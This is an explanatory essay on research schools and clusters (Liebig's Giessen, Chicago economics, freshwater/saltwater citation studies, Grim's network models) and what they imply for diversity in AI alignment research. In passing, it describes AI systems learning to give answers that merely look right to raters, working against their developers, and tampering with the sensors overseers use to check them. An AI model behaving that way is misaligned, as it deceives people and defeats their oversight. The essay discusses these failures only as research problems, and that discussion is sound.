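# Do research clusters produce distinct approaches, and what does this mean for AI alignment?

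## What research schools, clusters and alignment research are

Researchers in most fields cluster in a small number of cities and institutions. A few of these places are known for a distinct approach as well as for their output, such as Chicago in economics and Santa Fe in complexity science. Historians and sociologists of science have asked for decades whether gathering in one place gives researchers a distinctive way of thinking, and whether science as a whole benefits when it does.

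The question now bears on AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and stay safe as they become more capable. One standard problem is that developers often train a system by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which may teach it to produce answers that look right to the rater, whether or not they are right. The field is young and small, and much of it is concentrated in a few places. If most of its researchers share a mistake, there may be few people elsewhere to notice.

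### Clusters, schools, agendas and monocultures

A cluster is a group of researchers concentrated in one place or in a few linked institutions. Berkeley, California, is a cluster for alignment research, with the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the nonprofits Redwood Research and METR. Researchers in a cluster may disagree about nearly everything, and they need not be in the same city. In *Research Schools and Their Histories*, the historian of science John Servos (1993) recounts Derek de Solla Price's idea of the "invisible college", a network of perhaps a hundred scientists who swap drafts, attend the same meetings and share questions and techniques.

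A research school is a cluster that shares methods, questions and standards, and passes them on to its students. Historians usually start from Gerald Geison's definition, which Servos calls canonical. Geison defined a school as a small group of mature scientists who pursue a fairly coherent programme alongside advanced students, in one institution and in direct, continuous contact. The usual example is Justus Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen, in Germany, in the 1830s and 1840s. Liebig's students learned combustion analysis, in which the chemist burns a sample and works out its composition from the combustion products. The technique gave them a steady supply of problems that they could solve in limited time by a predictable method. Servos doubts that schools mainly teach technique. He suspects that masters chiefly pass on a sense of which problems matter and the enthusiasm to persevere,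 and that an unusually vivid textbook can sometimes do the same.

For a long time, calling a group of scientists a "school" was partly an insult. August Kekulé, who had studied under Liebig and then learned from three other chemists, was proud of no longer belonging to any school. In 1972 the sociologist Diana Crane reserved the word for groups whose disciples accept a leader's ideas uncritically and may found their own journal to escape outside referees. Thomas Kuhn at first placed schools in the period before a science matures, but later allowed that mature sciences have a few, whose rivalries end quickly. Historians who went on to study particular laboratories found rival schools within one specialty that lasted for decades, even generations, and had incompatible ideas of what counted as a proper question or answer. If they are right, distinct approaches can survive in a mature science.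 But Servos cautions that historians like conflict because it makes a good story, and that they may have found more of it than there was.

A research agenda is a programme of work with its own account of the problem and of how the work would solve it. Alignment researchers often call the account of how the work would solve the problem a "theory of change". Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* surveyed the projects on offer in four training programmes in December 2026 and treated each project as a clue to the agenda of the senior researcher behind it. In the AI control agenda, for example, researchers suppose that a capable model may be working against its developers, and they try to design monitoring and restrictions that would prevent serious harm even if it is. A school can include several agendas, some of which may also have followers in other schools.

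A monoculture is a field in which most work shares the same assumptions and methods, so that one mistake can affect all of it. The word comes from farming. Irish farmers in the 1840s relied heavily on one variety of potato, and a single blight ruined it across the country. AI safety research shares at least one feature of a monoculture, which is heavy reliance on one way of measuring results. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten large conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, 94% relied on automated metrics, meaning scores that software computes, as opposed to evidence from people or from systems in everyday use. The percentage is rough because the classification is based on titles and abstracts, but only a large error would change the overall finding. A shared measuring method doesn't make the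 field a full monoculture, because researchers can use automated scores to test opposing ideas, though they can't easily use those scores to discover that the scores themselves are misleading.

### Who does alignment research, and how many people

"Alignment" and "AI safety" overlap, and most counts cover AI safety, the wider category. Silva and Oduro define safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, against dangers including misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper on stopping criminals from getting weapons advice from a chatbot would count as safety research, though it may not concern the chatbot's own aims.

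Four kinds of organization do alignment research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on a list of 35 laboratories to collect safety papers, and the list includes all four: companies that build AI systems (Anthropic, Google, Meta), nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Companies have the best access to the strongest models, universities train students, and government institutes can examine models on the public's behalf. Some nonprofits do experiments, some do theory, and some mainly evaluate other people's systems.

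Nobody keeps a register of people in the field, and published estimates count different things. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. That total includes policy and other work besides research. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, has put the number working on misalignment alone at "thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations.

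Other numbers in the same guide make Todd's higher figure easier to believe. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has nearly 1,000 former students in full-time safety jobs. If the field had only a thousand people, these former students would make up almost all of it, which is implausible. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train newcomers, also expect about 2,000 people to complete safety research fellowships in 2026. Some of those people will leave the field and others will complete more than one programme, but a total in the low thousands by the end of 2026 seems a reasonable estimate. The share who do alignment research in the narrow sense is unknown.

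The numbers are smaller inside the leading companies. Olson (2026) remarked in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives a count of roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat points out that the count lumps together teams without defining what they do. Total headcount may also be the wrong base, since many employees work in sales or administration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that top AI companies employ on the order of 5,000 researchers. The safety share would be about 7% of that number,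 though the two estimates do not cover the same set of firms.

Paper counts are another measure of the field. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro examined, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The total number of accepted papers roughly tripled over the same years, so safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Most conference papers have several authors, which suggests that many more people contribute to safety research than work on it full time. The count leaves out work published only on company websites and forums, and the field developed largely outside universities.

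### Productive, distinct, independent, right

Admirers of a famous cluster tend to treat several different claims as one. One of these is that the cluster is productive, which means only that it turns out many papers, students or useful inventions. Servos notes that the chemist Henry Armstrong praised August Hofmann's school for the technical chemists it gave to industry. The school would deserve that praise even if all of Hofmann's theories had been false.

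A cluster is distinct to the extent that its methods and questions differ from those elsewhere. A very productive cluster may not be distinct, because it may do the same work as others, only faster. A distinct approach can also be mistaken. In the early nineteenth century, many German universities had a representative of the "Philosophy of Nature", a speculative school quite unlike the mathematical physics then advancing in France, and German scientists had to abandon it before exact science could become established.

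Whether a school is right is a separate question, and how it treats its critics is a poor guide to the answer. Armstrong accused the followers of Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, of treating unbelievers as heretics and controlling the journals. They may have done both, but they had the better theory. Ostwald's camp held that salts split into charged particles when they dissolve in water. Armstrong rejected the idea, but chemistry textbooks now teach it, with amendments.

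Two lines of work are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Two laboratories that run the same experiment on separate instruments do not have distinct approaches, but a fault in one instrument does not affect the other's result. Conversely, two feuding groups with different methods may both rely on the same flawed data. Differences and disagreements between groups are therefore only rough signs of independence. Judging independence requires identifying what would make each line of work fail and checking whether they share any of those causes.

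### What independence is worth

Suppose that a field has five approaches to a problem, that each has a 20% chance of success, and that one success is enough. If the approaches are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. The chance that at least one works is the remainder:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If the five approaches all succeed or all fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20%, no better than with a single approach. The average number of successes is one (five times 20%), the same as if the approaches were independent, but the field gets either five solutions or none.

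Real cases lie somewhere between. Let all five approaches require a common assumption, and let that assumption have a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others; if it is false, none works. Each approach taken alone still has a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4). For the field as a whole, the chance of at least one success is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) ≈ 46%

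The outcomes of any two approaches have a correlation of only 0.25, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. Yet this correlation removes 21 of the 47 percentage points that full independence would have added.

Adding more approaches that need the same assumption barely helps. Ten more would raise the overall chance of success to just under 50%, and no number could raise it above 50%. Replacing one of the original five with a 20% approach that does not need the assumption raises it to 55%. If the replacement works only when the assumption is false, and then has a 40% chance, the overall chance is 64%. Even a replacement with a 5% chance of success would raise the overall chance very slightly if it did not need the assumption, although a funder who ranked proposals individually by their chance of success would reject it.

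These calculations depend on three conditions that may not apply to alignment. First, somebody has to recognise which approach works before relying on it. Second, splitting the field five ways must not weaken each approach too much. If putting everyone on one approach would raise its chance of success above 67%, the field should do that. Third, one success has to be enough. If safety requires all five pieces to work, independence becomes a disadvantage, because the chance of success is 20% if the pieces succeed or fail together but about 0.03% if they are independent. So people who disagree about the value of variety in alignment research may be disagreeing about whether the problem needs one good solution or several that work jointly.

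### Measuring concentration

The chance of success of a research approach is rarely known, so studies of variety usually measure something easier, such as how a field divides its papers or money. A common summary is the effective number, which is one divided by the sum of squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ is the share of the first funder or topic, p₂ that of the second, and so on. If a field has five funders, one supplying 60% of the money and the others 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. The effective number of funders is one divided by 0.40, or 2.5, which means the money is as concentrated as if it came from two and a half funders of equal size. With five equal shares, the effective number would be five.

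The result depends on how the analyst defines the categories. For example, if the shares belong to topics and the analyst splits the 60% topic into two topics of 30% each, the effective number rises from 2.5 to about 4.5, even though no researcher has changed what they do.

Studies of who works with whom measure homophily, the share of links, such as joint papers, that connect people in the same group. Interpreting this share requires accounting for group sizes, because if one camp has 90% of a field's researchers and another has 10%, random pairing alone would give a homophily of 82%.

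The arithmetic of the five approaches depends on whether they could fail together, which neither measure captures, because work on many topics can rest on one shared assumption. Imagine three laboratories with three separate funders. One tries to read a model's internal workings, another monitors the reasoning that the model writes out, and the third stress-tests its behaviour before release. The effective number is three by topic and by funder, and if the laboratories never write papers together, homophily is 100%. Yet all three may assume that the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. If those systems turn out to be quite different, all three programmes could fail at once.

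## Four views of clustering and convergence

The three laboratories could have come to share their assumption about language models for different reasons. The researchers may have picked the idea up from one another. Funders may prefer projects that can start on existing models. Or the evidence may favour the assumption, so that any competent person would make it. Writers on research communities tend to stress one of these explanations. Those who stress imitation advise keeping groups apart, those who stress funding advise changing what the field rewards, and those who stress evidence advise leaving the agreement alone. Others think the main problem is that groups are too isolated, and want more contact between them.

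### Separation protects inquiry

In *Threshold Phenomena in Epistemic Networks*, the philosopher Patrick Grim argues that a scientific community may learn more when its individual scientists hear less about other people's latest results. In the seventeenth century, investigators mostly communicated by letter, each with a few others. The internet now connects nearly everyone in a field to nearly everyone else. Grim thinks the older arrangement was better for some topics and some goals, including accuracy.

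One of Grim's examples is the search for the best combination of radiation and chemotherapy. Each team tries one combination and counts how many patients recover. Suppose many combinations work fairly well, and a narrow range of others works better. At first, some team will probably be trying a fairly good combination, and nobody will be trying the best one. If every team sees every result, they all move towards the most successful combination so far. Grim calls the treatment they settle on "best in show", meaning the best that anyone has tried, which may not be the best there is. If each team hears from only two others, news of that combination spreads slowly, and a team trying different combinations may find the better range in the meantime.

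The argument has three premises:

1. On a hard problem, the answer that looks best early on is often not the best answer.
2. Researchers move towards whatever looks most successful in the work they can see.
3. The more of one another's work they can see, the sooner they all end up in the same place.

A closely connected community is therefore more likely to settle on a second-rate answer. Philosophers use the term "transient diversity" for the period when a community is still testing several approaches. This period lasts longer when the community's members are loosely connected.

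Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, repeat the point about the seventeenth century but add a drawback. In their computer simulations, the communities that find the best answer most often are generally the slowest to agree on it. A doctor with patients to treat this year may prefer a good answer now to a better one later. The researchers also admit that their simulated scientists, who care about the truth and have no funders, careers or loyalties, are idealised.

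The argument is harder to apply to alignment. Much alignment research concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers can't count successes the way a cancer team counts recoveries. They may then follow whatever merely looks successful, which is a reason to keep some of them from watching the others too closely. But separate groups would also have trouble finding out which was right, and rival ideas could survive untested for a long time.

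If Grim is right, loosely connected communities should do better on hard problems but lose their advantage on easy ones, which have no tempting wrong answer. Grim's own simulations fit the prediction about easy problems, since every kind of network found the answer and the most connected ones found it first. It would count against the view if closely connected fields solved hard problems more reliably. It would also count against it if groups with hardly any contact made the same mistakes anyway, perhaps because they had learned from the same textbooks or depended on the same funder, since separation would then slow them down without any benefit.

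### Incentives narrow the field

Grim's scientists converge because they see too much of one another's work, but John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes pressures that would make researchers converge even if they never met. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) starts from an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because the light is there. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", or working on easy problems rather than the ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

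Most of his explanation is about who stays in the field. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Nobody in the story has acted foolishly, but if the same thing happens to hundreds of newcomers, most of those who remain will be working on easy problems. This happens because it is much easier to see whether a project has produced something than to measure whether it has improved humanity's chances.

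Wentworth thinks that AI companies select ideas in a similar way. For example, a chief executive who wants to be the first to build powerful AI also needs a safety strategy, and might consult two thinkers. One believes that alignment is so difficult that nobody should race. The other's views, if read loosely, allow racing. The company adopts a version of the more convenient view, and the chief executive may sincerely believe it.

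He also gives a psychological explanation, which he calls flinching away. Another imaginary researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by deciding that the simpler version is useful progress or that future AI systems will deal with the rest.

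In Wentworth's experience, the people who do not flinch mostly have about the technical skill of a physicist a few years past the doctorate. He blames the field's recruiting, which has relied on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He would recruit physicists instead and have them form a community "mostly-separate from the current field" to protect them from the field's rewards. Grim would recommend something similar, but to protect researchers from one another's early results.

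The selection story is plausible, but it doesn't show that the field is working on the wrong things. Funders would favour Bob whether or not debate was a good approach, and Wentworth says that the easy problems could be the right ones. *The Field of AI Alignment* assumes they are not and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The flinching story has a worse problem, which is that it is very hard to refute. If Carol defends her choice, Wentworth counts her defence as a rationalisation, but a researcher who had picked the easier problem for good reasons would say much the same.

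If incentives explain the convergence, agendas that yield quick, visible results should grow fastest, and people should tend to leave the hard problems early. Researchers with secure funding and a free choice of topic should pursue more varied agendas than those who must renew a grant every year. It would count against this view if the secure researchers chose the same agendas as everyone else, and even more so if work on the easy problems later solved the hard ones.

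### Are new agendas appearing?

Wentworth's complaint assumes that the field has narrowed, but not everyone agrees. People on a forum for effective altruists argued about this when, by one participant's count, only about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety. That participant wanted tens of thousands, reasoning that more researchers would produce more agendas and so raise the odds that one of them was right.

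A commenter replied that growth had done the opposite, and that the number of promising new agendas had fallen over the previous five years. The commenter argued that large groups drift towards conformity, and that the pandemic had shown how far this can go. In 2020, more countries and laboratories than ever before could have tried something different, yet health authorities nearly everywhere adopted the same policies at about the same time.

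Another participant thought this was wrong about alignment, which they saw as being in the middle of a "Cambrian explosion" of research groups and agendas. The commenter accepted that there were many new groups but denied that they had brought new agendas, saying that almost everything on the list was at least five years old, though some of it had changed form. The commenter saw eliciting latent knowledge, for instance, as a new take on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

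The disagreement is mostly about how to count. Eliciting latent knowledge counts as a new agenda only if it is separated from scalable oversight, which is an old one. As with the effective number of topics, the total can change without any change in the research. It would be more useful to ask whether the two approaches would fail for the same reason. The count also depends on which agendas people consider "promising". As the first participant pointed out, people who have lost hope of solving alignment will find every new agenda unpromising, so they will count fewer promising agendas whatever researchers produce.

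Even if new agendas have become rarer, the reason may be harmless. The first people in the field had to invent agendas because there were none to join, but newcomers can now choose from several. Newcomers may also defer too much to established researchers, which would be more worrying.

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran Refine, a three-month programme that paid five people to develop approaches radically different from the existing ones. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), the organiser scores the programme zero out of five on that goal. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established work. One was still developing an agenda, another had moved into helping the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training. The organiser blames the applicant pool first. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups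 that effective altruists and people in related intellectual circles already read, so it had no real chance of attracting people such as linguists or sociologists.

Refine's participants had money, freedom and explicit encouragement to be different. Several alignment researchers thought the participants finished with a deep understanding of the problem, but none produced a radically new agenda. That is roughly what would happen if understanding the problem led people to the same few approaches. Somebody who blames incentives could still say that the filtering happens at recruitment, before anyone receives a stipend, and a programme with five participants and no comparison group can't settle the matter. The organiser also came to doubt the goal itself, because training people to find new directions leaves somebody else to work out what would solve alignment.

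### Convergence is mostly learning

Two years before the streetlight essay, Wentworth gave a much more cheerful account of agreement. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, he compares the problem to a game in which a player must look several moves ahead to see the difficulties. He says most people in the field are new and haven't looked that far, but they converge more the longer they stay. He gives the example of himself, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, who were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He says they came to it from "extremely different directions", in his case biology and economics, and calls this convergent evolution.

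A reader on another forum used this interview to answer someone who wanted alignment researchers to try a wider range of approaches. If researchers had ended up on similar agendas because each found them the most promising, the reader would rather they kept working on those agendas than spread out for the sake of variety. Both accepted that the solution might come from taking existing approaches further.

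The argument needs two premises: that capable researchers reached the agenda separately, and that their mistakes would have led them to different places. The second premise is easy to overlook. Suppose that a problem has ten possible agendas, only one of them right, and that each researcher has a 40% chance of picking the right one. Those who go wrong scatter evenly over the other nine. If three researchers choose separately and all pick the same agenda, the chance that it is the right one is

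0.4³ / (0.4³ + 9 × (0.6/9)³) = 96%

If two of them merely copied the third, the chance is still 40%. Now let them choose separately again, but let one of the wrong agendas be so much easier than the rest that everyone who goes wrong picks it. When all three agree, the chance that they are right is

0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³) ≈ 23%

Agreement is now a bad sign, even though nobody copied anyone else, because three people are more likely to all fall for the easy agenda (22%) than to all find the right one (6%).

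Wentworth's example is weak on the first premise, as he partly concedes. In the AXRP interview, he says that in college he had read the "sequences", a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views many people associate with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had also followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. He replies that plenty of people had as much exposure and did not reach similar views, including many of MIRI's own employees. That is a fair answer to the claim that exposure explains everything, but it also makes the convergence less impressive, because agreement among three people is weak evidence if many others with a similar background reached different views.

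The streetlight essay attacks the second premise. Wentworth's two positions are consistent because he believes that the few people who look deeply converge on the hard core of the problem, while most of the others converge on what is easy. Even in the 2022 interview, he said that Redwood Research and Anthropic were not attempting the core problems. But someone who observes only that researchers agree can't tell whether they have converged on the hard core or on what is easy.

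If convergence is mostly learning, experienced researchers should agree more than beginners do, and people should change agendas after results come in. People who trained in other fields and had little contact with alignment researchers should sometimes arrive at the same agendas independently. The view would be less plausible if beginners agreed as much as experienced researchers, or if researchers changed agendas when funding shifted.

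### The trouble is too little contact

Advocates of joining AI safety with AI ethics think researchers in the two fields are already too far apart. AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems do now, such as biased automated decisions, and who should be held responsible for them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, argue that the two fields have complementary parts of the answer. Safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Roytburg and Miller think a system can't be truly safe unless it is just, and that a just system also has to be robust and controllable.

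Two complaints hinder cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics. Critics of AI safety say that its attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from people whom AI is already harming. Critics of AI ethics say that its recommendations are too vague to implement, since an engineer can't work out from a call for justice what to change in a model's training. Roytburg and Miller don't judge whether either complaint is right. They think the barriers are more social than intellectual, since the two fields have separate conferences, funders and university departments, and they find that more than four in five co-authorship links are between researchers in the same field. The subject matter still overlaps. Ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability both face the problem that nobody can read a model's workings.

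In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe how this divide leads each field to rediscover ideas that the other already has, while problems that lie between the two get no attention. Safeguards can also interfere with one another. For example, some methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups, but a team that measured only toxicity would have counted those methods as successful.

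Roytburg and Miller make three proposals. First, researchers should build joint tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its rules) and to treat groups fairly. Second, conferences should open tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and mixed panels should review them. Third, each field should borrow the other's tools. Interpretability methods could help auditors look for bias, and methods for involving the public could help decide which human values an AI system should follow.

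Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious, although they class 95.4% of the papers they examined as disengaged from the other field. They distinguish between joining communities, worldviews and problems, and argue only for joining problems. Merging the communities might be a mistake, because separate communities can follow parallel lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute, and Grim could agree with that.

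Grim and the advocates of contact disagree only in part. Grim's teams compete to find one answer, whereas Roytburg and Miller describe parts that have to work together. Safety and ethics researchers could share tests and tools and still keep their own standards of evidence. The two views conflict when contact changes which ideas people are willing to pursue, as it might if a mixed panel had to approve every paper.

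People who blame isolation should expect the two fields to keep reinventing each other's methods, and joint teams to catch failures that neither field catches alone. Their view would look mistaken if joint work produced little because the two fields use the same words for different problems. It would also be weaker if researchers in the two fields knew each other's work well and still had no use for it.

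### The factual questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh present harms against future ones. Much of the rest depends on facts.

Grim's argument matters for real clusters only if researchers in different places take distinct approaches. If economists in Chicago differ from economists elsewhere no more than they differ from one another, keeping Chicago apart preserves no distinct approach. A school that stays distinct for decades would be hard to explain if convergence is mostly learning, since researchers with access to the same evidence should move closer together.

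If different places once had distinct approaches, the internet or journal rankings may have gradually removed the differences. By Grim's reasoning, the cause would be the internet, because it lets everyone see the same results at once. Someone who blames incentives would instead point to rankings, which reward researchers everywhere for publishing the same kind of work in the same few journals. The two explanations call for different remedies, because slower communication would do little to change the work of a researcher whose promotion depends on the rankings.

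Grim and the advocates of contact disagree mainly about whether separation helps a community find the truth. The answer may depend on whether the problem needs one good solution or several parts that fit together.

How varied alignment research looks depends on what counts as a separate agenda, as the forum dispute shows. If the field is varied, Wentworth's complaint is much weaker, and there is less convergence to explain.

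The cause of convergence is harder to establish, because easy problems and good ideas can both attract many researchers. Evidence about how researchers choose what to work on might separate the two explanations, which counting agendas can't do. Such evidence could include whether they change direction after a failed experiment or after a new grant programme opens, and what those who gave up on the hard problems would have done with more time and money.

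## Chicago economics and the Santa Fe Institute

If places can have their own approaches, economics at the University of Chicago and complexity science at the Santa Fe Institute should be among the clearest examples. Chicago has a university department with permanent professors and doctoral students, while the Santa Fe Institute, in New Mexico, has no departments and relies mostly on visitors. The evidence on Chicago includes counts of which economics departments cite one another and hire one another's graduates, but the evidence on Santa Fe comes from histories and recollections.

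### How Chicago taught its approach

Chicago economists shared a set of tools called price theory, which explains people's behavior by the prices and other costs they face. For instance, a price theorist might explain why families have become smaller by pointing out that when wages rise, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on childcare. Economists can try the same reasoning on crime, marriage or farming, so students who mastered it could move into subjects that other economists left alone.

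Milton Friedman, the school's most famous member, described its spirit in more political terms, as a belief in free markets and scepticism about government intervention (quoted in *Freshwater, Saltwater, and Deepwater*, a study of finance research by Wójcik, Kreston and McGill, 2012). An economist can use the school's tools without sharing these political views, for example by using price theory to argue for a tax on pollution.

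Writers disagree about what made the Chicago school successful. Johan van Overtveldt, in his history of the school, credits a strong work ethic, faith in economics as a true science, promotion on academic merit alone, fierce debate, and isolation from other centres. Emmett (2011), in *Sharpening Tools in the Workshop*, thinks this culture resulted from how the department organised itself. He also doubts that Chicago's economists were naturally more brilliant than economists elsewhere.

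Emmett gives much of the credit to Theodore Schultz, who headed the department from 1946 to 1962 and believed that good research depends more on favourable organisation than on luck. Under Schultz, the department built the workshop system. Students first learned a common set of tools in price theory, monetary theory and statistics. They then joined a workshop, where the professors and doctoral students of one field met regularly to criticise work in progress, including dissertations. Emmett says that people often mistake these workshops for the ordinary seminars that every economics department has. The idea came partly from an attempt to design a laboratory for applied economics, and the workshops combined teaching and research in a way that could extend the Chicago approach to one field after another. Like combustion analysis in Liebig's laboratory, price theory gave students a steady supply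 of problems that they knew how to tackle.

Economists at the University of Chicago did not all share the Chicago approach. From 1939 to 1955, the university also housed the Cowles Commission, a group of mathematical economists who built statistical models of whole economies. Friedman severely criticized those models, and the group later moved to Yale. The presence of two quite different approaches on one campus is easier to explain by who taught and examined whom than by anything about the city.

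### Freshwater and saltwater

Some economists at other universities shared Chicago's approach. In 1976 the Stanford economist Robert Hall began calling one group of macroeconomists "freshwater" because they worked near the Great Lakes. Its leading members were Robert Lucas at Chicago, Thomas Sargent at Minnesota and Robert Barro at Rochester. Their rivals, many of them at universities near the Atlantic or the Pacific, became known as "saltwater" economists.

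The two groups disagreed about rational expectations, the assumption that people use all the information they have and don't keep making the same forecasting mistake. If the assumption holds, a government can't keep raising employment with surprise bursts of inflation, because people will come to expect them. Freshwater economists generally accepted the assumption as roughly true. Saltwater economists paid more attention to cases where it fails, drew more on John Maynard Keynes, and tended to be more willing to support government intervention.

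Economists also disagree about whether the division lasted. Gregory Mankiw of Harvard wrote in 2006 that it had faded by the 1990s, as the original opponents retired and more civil people replaced them. Paul Krugman, then at Princeton, wrote in 2009 that the two camps' views had never really converged. Both relied on their own impressions of the profession.

### Counting citations between departments

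In *Is Economics a House Divided?*, Önder and Terviö looked for the division in citations. They collected 97,526 articles published in 102 economics journals between 1990 and 2010 and identified each citing and cited author's university. Each article counted for one unit, split equally among its references. If an MIT economist's article cited 20 works and four came from Harvard, those four counted as 0.2 units from MIT to Harvard.

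They left out citations within the same university, which made up over a tenth of the total and would have made every group look inward. For each remaining pair of universities, they then compared the actual citations with what the cited university's general popularity would predict:

deviation = (share of A's outside citations that go to B) − (average share that the other universities give B)

Suppose Rochester gives 8% of its outside citations to Minnesota, and the others give Minnesota 5% on average. The deviation is three percentage points, which suggests that Rochester's economists have a special interest in Minnesota's work.

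Önder and Terviö used citation patterns to group universities, without specifying in advance which were freshwater. They took the 20 most influential universities and compared all 92,378 ways of splitting them into two groups of ten. For each split, they added up the differences between actual citations among universities in the same group and the citations predicted by popularity alone. They kept the split with the highest total, which is the one where economists cite the other group least relative to that prediction.

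The winning split looks much like Hall's. Chicago, Minnesota and Rochester are on one side, with Northwestern, Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon, Wisconsin, Cornell, New York University and UCLA. Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Berkeley, Stanford, Yale, Columbia, Michigan, the London School of Economics and UC San Diego are on the other. The division isn't really geographical, since New York University and UCLA are near the sea and Michigan is in the Great Lakes region. Two universities on the same side exchanged 13.67 units of citations on average, 16.2% more than the 11.76 exchanged by two on opposite sides.

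A search through 92,378 splits will find one that looks strong even if no schools exist. Önder and Terviö therefore ran the same search on artificial networks, which they made by shuffling the deviations at random while keeping each university as popular as it really was. They made 10,000 networks each for the top 12, 16 and 20 universities and 2,000 for the top 24. Only one of these 32,000 networks had a division as strong as the real one.

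They also examined nine fields separately, using the four most influential journals in each and the 16 universities that mattered most in that field.

| Field | Extra citation within the same group | Random networks with a division at least as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Econometrics | 40.8% | under 0.1% |
| Macroeconomics and money | 32.6% | under 0.1% |
| Public economics | 31.7% | 2.7% |
| Growth and development | 24.0% | 5.8% |
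| International economics | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Labour economics | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| Microeconomic theory | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| Industrial organisation | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| Finance | 2.8% | 19.1% |

The two columns don't match exactly because the random test weights every university equally and the percentages do not. The macroeconomics result is what one would expect from Hall's story, and the universities divide in macroeconomics almost exactly as they do overall. But macroeconomics doesn't explain the whole pattern. Önder and Terviö found nearly the same two groups after removing macroeconomics journals, and a very similar pair using five leading general journals.

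Econometrics, the study of statistical methods for economics, fits this account less well. It is the most divided field, but its groups are quite different from those in other fields, and it is the only one in which MIT and Harvard are on opposite sides. Political disagreement seems unlikely to divide people over statistical methods. Önder and Terviö suggest specialisation and hiring networks as possible causes, which could also explain some of the division in other fields.

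### Is 16% large?

Each university in the top 20 has nine others on its own side and ten on the opposite side, so if economists had no preference between the sides, about 47% of their citations to other top-20 universities would go to their own side. The 16% preference raises that share to about 51%, a difference of roughly one citation in 27. In macroeconomics the share is about 54%.

Some of this small difference may come from searching for the best split. The random networks for the top 16 universities contained no schools, yet in 5% of them the best split produced an excess of more than 8.5%. Önder and Terviö call their result statistically very significant but very far from two isolated schools, which seems right. The gap between AI safety and AI ethics looks far wider, with more than four in five co-authorship links staying within one field, although writing a paper together is a much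 closer tie than citing one.

Other methods of finding groups give a less certain answer. Önder and Terviö tried two, Louvain and MapEquation, that don't need the number of groups to be set in advance. With 24 universities, both found two groups much like the original ones. With 20, Louvain found the same two groups but MapEquation found only one. With 16 or 12, both found only one. A search for two equal groups will always produce two, so it matters that methods without this requirement often find a single community at the top of the profession.

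The most surprising result is that Chicago falls near the middle. Önder and Terviö scored each university by how far its economists favoured saltwater work, with zero as the average for all universities. Among the top 20, scores run from −2.1 at Minnesota to 1.4 at Berkeley. Chicago scores −0.2, close to Stanford and Yale. In the last years of the data, Chicago economists cited saltwater universities more than the average institution did.

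Önder and Terviö partly explain this by noting that Chicago is by far the most cited freshwater university and that their method ignores Chicago economists' citations of Chicago work. But in a rough check using their data, Chicago doesn't look unusually inward. About 19% of the traceable citations by Chicago authors went to Chicago work, and the equivalent figures were 20% for Harvard and 18% for MIT. These figures include authors' citations of their own papers. Economists at Minnesota and Rochester seem to have drawn on Chicago work a good deal more than Chicago economists drew on theirs. Perhaps a school's followers are easier to recognise from their citations than its leaders are, because the leaders have to argue with economists from every school.

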